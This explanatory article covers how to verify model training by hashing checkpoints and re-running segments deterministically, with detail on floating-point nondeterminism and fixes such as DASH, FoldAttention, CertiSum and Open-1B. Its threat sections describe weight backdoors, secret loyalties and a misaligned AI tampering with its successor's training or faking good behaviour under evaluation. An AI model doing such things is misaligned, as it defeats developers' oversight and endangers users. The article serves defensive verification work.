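# Verifying model weights during training by deterministic re-runs of checkpoints

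## Why weights in training have no reference hash

Re-running checkpoints is a method, still largely at the research stage, for checking whether an AI model was trained the way its developer declared. A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. At intervals, the trainer (the party that runs the training) saves a copy of the run, called a checkpoint. A verifier (the party that checks the training) can later load a checkpoint, repeat the computation that followed, and compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint. If the two agree, the recorded weights are what the computation produces. If they disagree, either someone interfered or the repetition was inexact, and telling which is a large part of the difficulty.

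The lack of a reference hash is why there is interest in deterministic training, which produces bit-for-bit identical weights each time anyone runs the same recipe under the same stated conditions. The recipe is the declared code, data order, settings and random seeds, which together determine what every step should compute.

Developers can verify a finished model without re-running its training. They can hash the final weights, store the hash somewhere safe, and check the weights against it whenever the model loads. A model in training has no such reference hash, in part because training keeps changing the weights.

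### What one training step does

A training step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of data. The program runs the model on the batch and scores its errors with a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

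*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the list of weights before step *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, and the learning rate *η* is a small number the developer picks.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two inputs. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the inputs. The weights start at (1, 2) and *η* is 0.05. The first batch holds one example, with inputs (3, 1) and a correct answer of 4. The model predicts 5, so the error is 1, the gradient is (3, 1), and the step moves the weights to (0.85, 1.95). The model would now predict 4.5 on the same example. The next batch has inputs (1, 2) and a correct answer of 6. The model predicts 4.75, so the error is −1.25, the gradient is (−1.25, −2.5), and the weights move to (0.9125, 2.075).

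If the same two batches had come in the opposite order, the weights would have ended at (0.8625, 2.0375). Each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step, so both the order and the content of the data affect the final weights.

Most optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates) also carry information from one step to the next. A common kind, momentum, keeps a running total of gradients. At each step the program multiplies the old total by, say, 0.9, adds the new gradient, and subtracts *η* times the result from the weights. In the example, the total after one step is (3, 1) and the weights are (0.85, 1.95), as before. At the next step the total becomes 0.9 × (3, 1) + (−1.25, −2.5) = (1.45, −1.6), and the weights become (0.7775, 2.03). If the machine crashes between the two steps and the trainer restarts from a file that holds only the weights, the total goes back to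 zero. The weights then become (0.9125, 2.075), even though the run resumed from the right weights and used the right batch.

Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two such running values for every weight. A re-run must also restore the random-number state, because training programs use random numbers to shuffle data or temporarily switch off parts of the network. A checkpoint must therefore save the whole training state at a given step: weights, optimizer values, random-number state and position in the data.

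*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep learning runs, gives an example of such a record. It divides a run into segments, each covering the training steps between two consecutive checkpoints. For every segment, the scientist who trains the model records the weights at the start and end, the indices of the batches used, and the starting states of the optimizer and of augmentation (random changes to training examples, such as flipping an image). Someone with this record can restore the starting state, train on the same batches and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

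### The check that works for a finished model

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, and flipping one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits.

To protect a finished model, the developer hashes its weight files, signs the hash and stores it where an intruder cannot reach it. Before serving the model, each machine hashes its own copy and loads it only if the hash matches the stored reference. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on keeping AI systems free of secret modifications, recommends repeating the comparison periodically while the model is in service. The check is meant to catch a model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with its weights. Banerjee points out in The Substrate, a compute policy newsletter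 from the research institute IAPS, that a swap bypasses every protection of the training data.

The check is extremely sensitive, and it needs to be because an attack can change very few weights. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model, so that a trigger in the prompt would make it comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, the attack succeeded on 47.8% of the requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%, so an ordinary user would have noticed very little. All the edits were in a memory component separate from the main network, so a hash of the main network alone would still have matched the original. A hash of every file would have revealed the change, and Fogel and colleagues supply a tool that detects such tampering before the model loads.

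A hash checked at load time can't detect changes made after loading. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that attackers who control a server's firmware or system software could bias a model while it runs. This is a good reason to repeat the hash comparison and to send it through a hardware-enforced channel, as Banerjee and Aarne would ideally do. A more basic gap is that weights that were already bad when the developer signed them will still pass the check.

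### Why it fails during training

The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family of public language models for studying how training unfolds. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps, and each step produced a new set of weights that was correct only for that step. A reference hash of any set would have been out of date after the next update.

The reference hashes could not have been prepared in advance either. No formula gives the right weights for step 70,000 from the training recipe, so a developer would have to run all 70,000 steps to get them, and would then already have the model. Banerjee and Aarne give this as the reason verifying integrity is significantly harder in training than in service.

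The trainer can still hash every checkpoint when the program saves it, and there are good reasons to do so. The hash can show that the file has not changed since the save, but not that its weights were the right result of the recipe.

In the earlier two-weight model, without momentum, the recipe leads from (1, 2) to (0.85, 1.95). Suppose an intruder with access to the machine's memory changes 1.95 to 1.90 just before the save. The program writes (0.85, 1.90) to disk and hashes what it wrote, so a year later the file still matches its hash. Exposing the edit requires a re-run, which starts from (1, 2), computes the gradient again and shows that the second weight should have been 1.95. If training continues from (0.85, 1.90) without further tampering, every later step will pass inspection, since each one follows correctly from the weights before it. Only a re-run that covers the altered step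 will find a mismatch.

An accident with the public Pythia files shows that hashing can catch some errors without a reference. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how a model's internal representations develop over training, required the weights of every checkpoint in a run to have a different hash. This rule needs no reference because the weights should change between any two saved steps. It caught a widely mirrored copy of Pythia-2.8B in which checkpoints with different labels held identical weights. A separate community report found byte-identical files from step 0 to step 6,300. Checking file sizes or whether the model loads would have missed the problem. Comparing each file with a hash taken on upload would also have missed it, because the files were intact but contained the wrong weights.

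Hashing succeeds here, but only because the weights did not change at all. Changing a single weight makes a checkpoint differ from its neighbours, so tampered weights would satisfy the rule as well as untampered ones.

Verification by re-running still needs hashes. If the trainer could replace checkpoints after learning which segment the verifier wants to see, the comparison would be worthless. The trainer therefore has to make a commitment, which is a hash published or locked away in advance so that any later change to the data can be detected. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets one short value commit to many checkpoints.

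### Who would alter the weights, and to what end

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by their purpose. Sabotage makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, and they expect performance tests to reveal it fairly easily. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A simple case might be a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a sign that the model is writing code for a government agency. A secret loyalty, where the model advances the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger, would be the hardest to find.

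They consider states the most likely attackers, given their budgets, their stocks of undisclosed software flaws and their record of operations against industrial control systems. Insiders come next, since an engineer on the training team has direct access to the weights, and an executive may be able to override security controls and explain unusual access as business. Insiders are a particular problem for hashing because whoever controls the run may also control the program that takes the hashes. A third possibility is a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. AI companies want their models to automate AI research, and a misaligned model doing that work would have many chances to tamper with its successor's training.

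Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits to the weights much less worrying than poisoned training data, which a re-run would reproduce along with everything else. They argue that crude edits are easy to notice. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump compared with the curve that developers log at each checkpoint. Banerjee cautions, however, that developers may be moving so fast that they never look.

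The argument seems right about crude edits, but *BadEngram* is evidence that edits can be subtle. Its attack optimises the altered parameters to produce the hidden behaviour while penalising any departure from the model's normal output. In a small model that Fogel and colleagues built to study the mechanism, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6%. A change like that would probably leave little trace in a loss curve. An attacker who copies a checkpoint, trains it a little further on malicious examples and puts it back would probably leave little trace either.

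*BadEngram* attacks a model whose training is over, so it doesn't show whether such an edit would survive further training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) considers this problem in a year-long training run. If an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine, ordinary training in months ten to twelve could remove it. The attacker must therefore also train the model to resist changes to its values, including by faking good behaviour when it suspects that evaluators are trying to change them. Tampering at the very end is easier, but companies keep updating frontier models after release, so the attacker can't count on any particular step being the last. This suggests that verifiers should check the training just before each release most closely, since checking only the first, longest phase would miss the period when an edit is most likely to last.

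### Repeating the run to recover a reference

One could try to solve the problem by recording every training step. Banerjee and Aarne describe a record that might hold each step's weights before and after the update, gradients, optimizer values, settings, loss, random seeds and batch, but they expect it to create major storage bottlenecks. The weights alone of a model the size of Pythia-2.8B take up about 5.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them for 143,000 steps would take roughly 800 terabytes, and this is a very small model by current standards.

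Dave Banerjee, writing on The Substrate, proposes making training runs deterministic and re-running parts of them, which reduces storage but adds computation. If a run repeats exactly, the trainer can keep a checkpoint only every thousand steps, for example, and a verifier with the training recipe can regenerate the weights in between. To produce the missing reference hash, the verifier re-runs a segment and hashes the resulting weights, then compares this hash with the one the trainer committed to.

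*AI Integrity* calls the same idea promising, crediting Yonadav Shavit's paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, and warns that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Banerjee considers research the bottleneck, and *AI Integrity* likewise calls for more work on deterministic training and on verifying integrity during training. Later research, such as *Training Witnesses* (2026), takes up this problem.

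### Why an honest re-run can give a different hash

The obstacle is that computers store the numbers in a training run with limited precision and round after each operation. FP16, a 16-bit number format, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only even numbers.

In FP16, the result of 2048 + 1 + 1 depends on the order of addition. Going from left to right, 2048 + 1 should give 2049, which FP16 cannot represent. Because 2049 is exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. Adding the other 1 gives 2048 again by the same rule. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 = 2050, with no rounding. The two results are stored as 0110100000000000 and 0110100000000001, which differ only in the last bit but produce completely different hashes.

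The order of addition also matters for small numbers. If every number in the same sum is divided by 2048, the result is either 1 or 1 + 1/1024, depending on the order. A gradient is built from very long sums over many examples and many connections in the network. Chips split each sum into pieces, and the order in which they combine the pieces can vary with the chip, the software and sometimes the timing. Once two runs differ in one bit, the next step starts from slightly different weights and computes a slightly different gradient, so the discrepancy can grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) observe in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that two models trained on different types of GPU (the processors that do most AI training) can learn different weights even with the same data order and random seed. An auditor using a different type of GPU from the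 trainer's therefore can't verify the training just by comparing weights.

A hash makes this worse because it doesn't show how far apart two sets of weights are. A rounding error in one weight and a complete swap of the model both produce a mismatch, and a verifier can't tell from the hashes which one happened. The verifier can instead measure the distance between the weights and set a tolerance, the largest difference between recorded and re-run results that still counts as honest. *SciCheck* measures this difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. An attacker may be able to hide a change within any tolerance.

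The alternative is to eliminate the differences, which may be feasible because rounding is deterministic, so the same additions in the same order give the same bits every time. In a forum comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one researcher describes repeating identical runs of finished models and finding true non-determinism only in operations where parallel threads race to update the same value. The researcher concludes that determinism is the norm under fixed conditions. This is only weak evidence about training, since running a finished model is simpler than training one across many machines. *AI Integrity* describes training as a non-deterministic process. The two positions are compatible if the non-determinism comes from software and hardware choices that a trainer could make differently.

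## What makes two identical training runs differ, and how to make them match

A verifier who has the trainer's recipe and the same type of GPU can still end up with different weights. For two runs on the same hardware to differ, something has to change either the numbers that go in or the way the program adds them up. Rounding and parallel execution, the usual explanation, aren't enough on their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a short test that multiplies the same two random matrices a thousand times on one GPU. The result has identical bits every time because the GPU, although it rounds and works in parallel, always performs the additions in the same order.

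*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which requires repeated runs on one machine to produce the same bits, from reproducibility, which requires the same bits on different hardware as well. Determinism is easier to achieve, and it is enough for a verifier whose hardware matches the trainer's.

### Random seeds and data order

Trainers control random numbers by setting a seed, the starting value from which a generator computes its sequence. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's GPUs, describes fixing seeds as adding little overhead and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal.

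Giving two runs the same seed may not put the same random numbers in the same places. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that the random numbers a run draws also depend on how the system schedules work across machines. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, according to Donaghy and colleagues, the generator spreads its output over thousands of parallel lanes, and which lane draws which number depends on how the program divides the work. Their remedy is a counter-based generator, which computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the number is the same regardless of which lane draws it or when. JAX, Google's machine learning framework, generates random numbers this way by default.

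Some runs also use random numbers in the arithmetic itself. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close it is to each neighbour, so a value 30% of the way from one representable number to the next is rounded up 30% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using it to shrink some gradients before GPUs exchange them. A re-run has to repeat the same random draws to match the original.

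The data must also arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders, the programs that feed batches to the GPUs, may well give a repeatable order, but that order changes with the number of GPUs. For Open-1B, a small language model built so that outsiders can re-run its training, Donaghy and colleagues defined the order before dividing the work among GPUs. Three random number generators, seeded only by constants of the run, choose which source supplies the next document, the order of files within each source and the order of documents within each file. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens (word fragments). With *R* GPUs, GPU *r* takes window *m* if *m* mod *R* = *r*. Window 13 goes to GPU 5 in a cluster of 8 and to GPU 13 in a cluster of 48, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

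Small details can break such a scheme. The seeds depend partly on the name of each data source, and Python's built-in hash of a name changes from one process to the next, so Donaghy and colleagues used SHA-256 instead. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader for TorchTitan, PyTorch's training framework, that also keeps batches identical across GPU counts as long as the data recipe stays fixed. This approach mostly adds bookkeeping, but it also restricts cluster size. Open-1B's batch consisted of 288 micro-batches (portions small enough for one GPU to process at once), which divide evenly among 48 GPUs but not among 40.

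### Atomic additions in the attention backward pass

Two training runs with the same data and the same random numbers can still differ in the order in which they add numbers. This order varies most obviously in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to use. The order of addition can vary in the backward pass, the half of a training step that computes the gradient, because the gradient for one query is a sum of contributions from all the keys it was compared with.

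FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels (a kernel is a program that runs on a GPU), splits the keys into tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's many processors. Each processor holds a piece of the same query's gradient and, by default, adds it to a shared total as soon as it is ready. These additions are atomic, so none can overwrite another, but their order isn't fixed. Small variations in timing change the order, which changes how the total is rounded.

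In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same backward pass ten times and compared the gradients. The largest deviation averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on which tokens could attend to which. With the deterministic version, it was exactly zero. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) tested whether ordinary kernels gave identical bits across three calls. FlashAttention-3 did so on 1 of 73 problem sizes, FlashAttention-4 on 3 of 141, and NVIDIA's cuDNN library on 11 of 136. A verifier who re-ran a training step with any of these kernels would almost certainly get a mismatch even if the trainer were honest.

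FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the processors add their partial results in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced the backward kernel's throughput by up to 37.9%.

### Why a fixed order leaves processors idle

Qiang and colleagues explain the loss with a simple timing model. Suppose a GPU has *n* processors and the attention layer has *m* heads, separate attention computations that run side by side or one after another. Each head has *n* tiles of keys and *n* tiles of queries. Each processor takes one key tile and works through the query tiles, spending time *c* on computation for each and then time *r* adding the result to the shared total.

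In full attention, every token can attend to every other. All the processors start with the first query tile and finish computing it together, but they have to add their results one at a time. The second processor waits *r*, the third 2*r* and the last (*n* − 1)*r*. Each then stays *r* behind the one before it, so none has to wait again, and the total time is *mn*(*c* + *r*) + (*n* − 1)*r*.

Language models normally use causal attention, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This removes nearly half the work, because the first key tile is used by all *n* query tiles but the last is used only by the last query tile. Under FlashAttention-3's fixed order, however, the computation takes almost as long as it would without this restriction. The processor with the last key tile has one piece to add, and it goes last in the queue for the last query tile. The processor with the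 first key tile reaches that query tile only at the end of its own list, so the processor with the least work waits for the one with the most. This happens again in every head.

DASH offers two schedules that reduce this waiting. The simpler one works through the query tiles from last to first. The tile that all processors share comes first, and processors with short lists finish early and move to the next head. The other, shift scheduling, starts each processor on a different query tile. With full attention and four processors, processor 1 visits query tiles 1, 2, 3, 4, processor 2 visits 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on. No two processors add to the same tile at the same time, so none has to wait. For causal attention, a variant also pairs long lists with short ones. The last column below gives the total time for four processors and two heads, with *c* = 3 and *r* = 1.

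| Attention | Schedule | Total time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | FlashAttention-3, deterministic | *mn*(*c* + *r*) + (*n* − 1)*r* | 35 |
| Full | DASH, shifted | *mn*(*c* + *r*) | 32 |
| Causal | FlashAttention-3, deterministic | about *mn*(*c* + *r*) + (*n* − 1)*r* | 35 |
| Causal | DASH, last tile first | about *m*(*n* + 1)(*c* + *r*)/2 + (*n* − 1)*r* | 23 |
| Causal | DASH, shifted and paired | *m*(*n* + 1)(*c* + *r*)/2 | 20 |

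In the shifted schedule for full attention, the pieces of query tile 1 arrive from processors 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order. This order is as deterministic as 1, 2, 3, 4, since it is the same on every run, but the sum can round differently. Two deterministic kernels can therefore give different results. A verifier needs to add the pieces in the trainer's order, which a deterministic mode alone does not guarantee.

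The model overestimates the possible speedup. For a large number of processors, it predicts that FlashAttention-3's deterministic causal pass takes almost twice as long as necessary, but Qiang and colleagues say they built it to guide scheduling, not to predict real times. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, DASH's deterministic backward kernel ran up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's. The theoretically best schedule was not always the fastest in practice. With full attention over 16,384 tokens, it was slightly slower than the baseline because processors need hundreds of clock cycles to signal one another. With larger heads, the paired causal schedule needed more registers (the fastest memory on the chip) than were available, and the simple last-tile-first schedule was faster.

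### What a slow kernel does to a whole run

A 37.9% drop in throughput means that the kernel takes about 61% longer. If that kernel accounts for a tenth of a training step, the step takes about 6% longer. The figures for whole models are therefore much smaller. When Qiang and colleagues timed a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times, DASH's gain over FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode was 2% to 10% on three language models, including Llama 3 8B. The gain averaged around 5% across all the models they tried, which they say matches ByteDance's internal experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

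Achanta's benchmarks, run on an H100, also suggest that 37.9% is at the upper end. FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode took 24% longer than its ordinary mode, and FlashAttention-4's took 19% longer. DASH was about 5% faster than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode on a grid of older-style attention layers, but no faster on eight layers shaped like those of current models.

FoldAttention avoids the waiting by making the order irrelevant. Whole numbers add exactly, so they give the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided. Before any addition, each processor computes the same upper limit on the size of the sum and uses it to set a common grid spacing. It then rounds its piece to the nearest grid point and adds it as a whole number. For example, with a spacing of 1/16, pieces of 0.30, 0.45 and −0.20 become 5, 7 and −3 sixteenths, which sum to 9/16, or 0.5625,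 in any order. The exact sum is 0.55. The real grid is finer, leaving 30 bits for the limit, and on data captured from a training run the overall error of FoldAttention's gradients matched FlashAttention-3's almost exactly.

Because no processor waits, determinism adds almost no time. On eight layer shapes from real models, Achanta's deterministic backward kernel was on average 1.29 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic one and 1.05 times as fast as the best non-deterministic kernel. On the grid of older-style layers, it was about 3% slower than the best non-deterministic kernel. The time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with non-deterministic kernels. Three runs of 2,000 steps from scratch ended with bit-identical weights, and their validation loss was within the range of the other kernels.

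This is the best evidence so far that deterministic attention can add almost no overhead, but the test was small. Each run covered about 33 million tokens, and the evaluation used a single H100, so it involved no sums between machines. The kernels also work only on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

DeepSeek-V4 handles attention in a third way. Each processor adds into its own buffer, and a later pass sums the buffers in a fixed order, so no processor waits for its turn during the main computation. This requires memory for the buffers and an extra pass, a tradeoff that Qiang and colleagues also describe for FlashAttention-2.

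### Split sums in matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a long sum of products. Usually one processor computes the whole sum, in order. If the result has too few numbers to keep the GPU busy, the kernel may split each sum into parts and give them to different processors, a method called split-K. For example, a sum of 4,096 products might become four sums of 1,024. If the processors then add their subtotals in whatever order they finish, rounding can make the result vary from run to run. Even if the order is fixed, splitting a sum into four parts can give a slightly different result from splitting it into two.

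The person who wrote the training code often doesn't know which method the GPU is using. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, picks a kernel from the dimensions of the matrices by rules that NVIDIA doesn't publish. Other software uses autotuning, which times many versions of a kernel at the start of a run and keeps the fastest. If two versions are about equally fast, chance can decide which one is kept, and a re-run may pick the other. Some programs leave the final translation into machine code to the GPU's driver, so a driver update can also change the bits.

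A trainer can deal with this by turning off split-K and recording the autotuner's choices, so that the verifier loads them and skips the timing. Qiang and colleagues expect turning off split-K to slow large-batch training only slightly, because there is enough other work to fill the GPU. Yang and colleagues cite a drop of about 20% in matrix multiplication throughput from fixing the order of additions, but that figure comes from running finished models, where batches are often small.

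Yang and colleagues also built a checker that reads two compiled kernels and establishes whether they always give the same bits. An autotuner can then search for the fastest kernel within a group of equivalent ones. Some settings are harmless, such as how many loads from memory the kernel keeps in flight, but the number of threads and the elements each one holds can change the order of addition. Yang and colleagues also worked out cuBLAS's hidden order of addition well enough to write open kernels that match it bit for bit on several recent NVIDIA GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. A verifier could therefore in principle re-run a step with different software, provided that it adds in the same order.

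DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, to get batch invariance, which means that a token's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch. This is more than a verifier needs, since a re-run uses the same batches as the original. Batch invariance ruled out split-K in most places, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that other optimisations let its kernels match or beat the speed of standard split-K in most major scenarios. One matrix multiplication, whose output is only 24 numbers wide, still needs split-K when batches are very small. In that case, the kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

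### Write order in mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models, including DeepSeek-V4, contain mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few of many small networks called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens travel between GPUs at every such layer. When several GPUs write to the same receiving buffer at once, each token's position in the buffer depends on timing. The backward pass later sums over the tokens in the buffer, so a different arrangement changes the order of addition.

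DeepSeek's solution fixes the positions in advance. Each GPU works out the order of its own tokens before sending them, and the receiving GPU keeps a separate part of the buffer for each sender, so a token's position no longer depends on when it arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its deterministic and batch-invariant kernels as minimal but gives no percentage, so the overhead is hard to compare with the measurements for attention.

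DeepSeek did this work for its own engineering purposes, not for outside verifiers. It reports that determinism helps to find hardware and software faults and to trace the numerical causes of loss spikes, and that bitwise agreement between training and later use keeps the model's behaviour consistent. ByteDance has a similar motive. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares production training runs bit by bit because small errors don't show up in summary figures such as the loss. Qiang and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, write that industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice.

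This is encouraging for verification, because developers already have their own reasons to do much of what it requires. But a developer hunting a bug has the original cluster, the internal kernels and the logs, and a verifier would need access to them too.

### Sums across machines

In data parallelism, the most common way of spreading training over many GPUs, each GPU computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The GPUs then combine these gradients through all-reduce, another long sum, so that they all apply the same update. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that communication libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL choose the order of addition based on message size, the number of GPUs and network layout.

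On an unchanged cluster, the trainer can set NCCL to use the same method every time. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues wanted an order of addition that a single device could later reproduce, so they wrote their own all-reduce. With four machines holding gradients *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the first round computes *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, and the second adds the two results. Each machine sends its whole gradient in every round, whereas NCCL passes smaller slices around a ring.

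They timed both methods on 804 megabytes of data per GPU. With two machines of eight GPUs each, the fixed order took 548 milliseconds and NCCL took 485. With four machines, the fixed order took 1,218 milliseconds and NCCL took 767. With six, the fixed order took 2,824 milliseconds, about 3.5 times as long as NCCL's 798, because the pairing scheme only fits powers of two and the two leftover machines need extra rounds.

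A complete Open-1B step on six machines took about 28 seconds, including about 6 seconds to hash the training state, so the extra two seconds added roughly 8%. The percentage is low because the rest of the step was very slow. The same model in optimised PyTorch, without hashing, took about 4 seconds per step on the same machines, where two extra seconds would have added about 50%. However, the cluster had a slow network, and the extra time would probably be much shorter on a faster network with the number of machines a power of two.

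DeepSeek-V4's training software sums the gradients of its experts differently. The GPUs first exchange pieces of the gradients, and each GPU then sums its share locally at higher precision. DeepSeek says this is for accuracy, but doing so should also make it easier to add the pieces in a fixed order, since each sum happens on one GPU.

### Restarts on a different number of machines

Machines fail during long training runs, and restarting from a checkpoint with fewer GPUs can change the order in which gradients are added, even if the data, seeds and software stay the same. Each GPU sums gradients over more micro-batches before the all-reduce, and the all-reduce has fewer terms. Training software also groups gradients into buckets before sending them, and rebuilding the buckets for a new number of GPUs can change the order again.

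Other ways of dividing the work have the same effect. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, and context parallelism splits long texts into chunks. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2025 paper, calls tensor parallelism one of the most critical unresolved sources of non-determinism in running models. Rhyner and colleagues used tensor parallelism to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two GPUs and on four. Repeating the two-GPU run gave the same bits, but the four-GPU run gave different ones. Even before any training, switching from two GPUs to four changed some of the model's predictions, and it changed 18 times as many in a 4-bit number format as in BF16, the usual 16-bit format. As trainers move to smaller formats to save money, re-runs will probably become more sensitive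 to how the work is divided across GPUs.

The fix with the least overhead is to keep the layout the same, or to log every change of layout so that the verifier can copy it. The alternative is to use arithmetic that gives the same bits in any layout. This can add little overhead if only the number of data-parallel GPUs changes. Rhyner and colleagues list an earlier system, EasyScale, at under 1% when the GPUs are all of one type. Tensor parallelism is harder. They put the overhead of the 2025 paper's method, which aligns the order of addition across GPUs, at 22% to 63%.

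CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' own method, takes advantage of the low precision of 4-bit numbers. In the sum 2048 + 1 + 1, the order mattered only because FP16 cannot represent 2049. Products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can often hold every intermediate result exactly, so any order gives the same answer. In 200 steps of training, this was true of 99.2% of the matrix multiplication results they examined. CertiSum quickly checks whether order could affect a result and uses a slower exact method when the check can't rule this out.

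With this method, they changed the data, tensor and context parallelism of the Qwen model and still got bit-identical training states for 200 steps. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training on larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. On the larger inputs, the method was still faster than their 16-bit training. A trainer who needs flexible layouts might therefore accept the slowdown, but the bit-identical result covers only 200 steps, which is a very short run.

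### What the training frameworks promise

According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode uses deterministic operations where they exist, stops with an error where they don't, and guarantees repeatability only within one release on one platform. The error helps a trainer who plans to have a run checked, because it reveals an unrepeatable operation before the run starts. XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, has a comparable switch for GPU operations. Neither setting guarantees that results will still match after a software upgrade.

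Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models across many GPUs, also has a deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 2%, which is low for a figure that includes the backward pass. They list it as repeatable only if the whole layout stays the same, including how the batch is divided and how many GPUs are used for data, tensor and context parallelism.

Switching on the deterministic mode flag is only part of the setup. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, which gives instructions for repeating reinforcement learning experiments with Megatron, also tells the user to set NCCL to use its ring algorithm, forbid non-deterministic kernels in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, set a fixed workspace for cuBLAS and uninstall FlashAttention-3. If the user misses one of these, the run may look normal but be impossible to repeat, so the user should repeat a few training steps and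 check that the results match bit for bit before starting a long run.

### Long runs reported as repeatable

Open-1B is the clearest public example of a long training run designed to be repeated bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for almost 28 days. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool for re-running any step. The run was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch, but the slowdown comes from making results match across different types of hardware, so it is a poor guide to how much determinism would slow training on a single type.

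Much larger runs use deterministic kernels too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Open-1B, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Outsiders can download the weights, but they can't repeat a segment without the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so the evidence that training repeats exactly at that scale comes from the developers.

### What a re-run has to copy

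For a run on one type of hardware, the verifier needs more than the recipe in its usual form. To get matching bits with standard software, the re-run has to copy:

- the full training state at the start of the segment;
- the same batches in the same order, with the same division into micro-batches;
- the same GPU model, driver and versions of the framework and its libraries;
- the same kernels, including whatever an autotuner chose in the original run;
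- the same determinism settings, including the method for sums between GPUs;
- the same parallel layout, with any change of layout at the step where it happened.

A single GPU can meet the last condition, which would be the most expensive one if it required a cluster as large as the trainer's. The GPU only has to add gradients in the order that the trainer's layout produced, which it can do by doing each GPU's work in turn. Open-1B's tool computes the gradients of the first GPU's micro-batches one after another and adds them up. It then does the same for the second GPU and adds that result to a running total for the machine. After all eight GPUs of a machine, it combines the total with those of the other machines, in the same pairs as the original all-reduce. It then applies the optimizer once.

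At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single machine, a verifier with one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, or roughly a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints. The original cluster took about 45 minutes for the same steps.

Model size is the other limit. Open-1B fits on one GPU, and its cluster never split a matrix multiplication between GPUs. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than any single GPU holds. A verifier with fewer machines than the trainer would have to move parts of such a model in and out of memory and split every sum that the trainer divided across GPUs at the same points. This is arithmetically possible, but Megatron's deterministic mode would not do it, because it guarantees identical bits only on the same layout.

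## Repeating a run on different hardware

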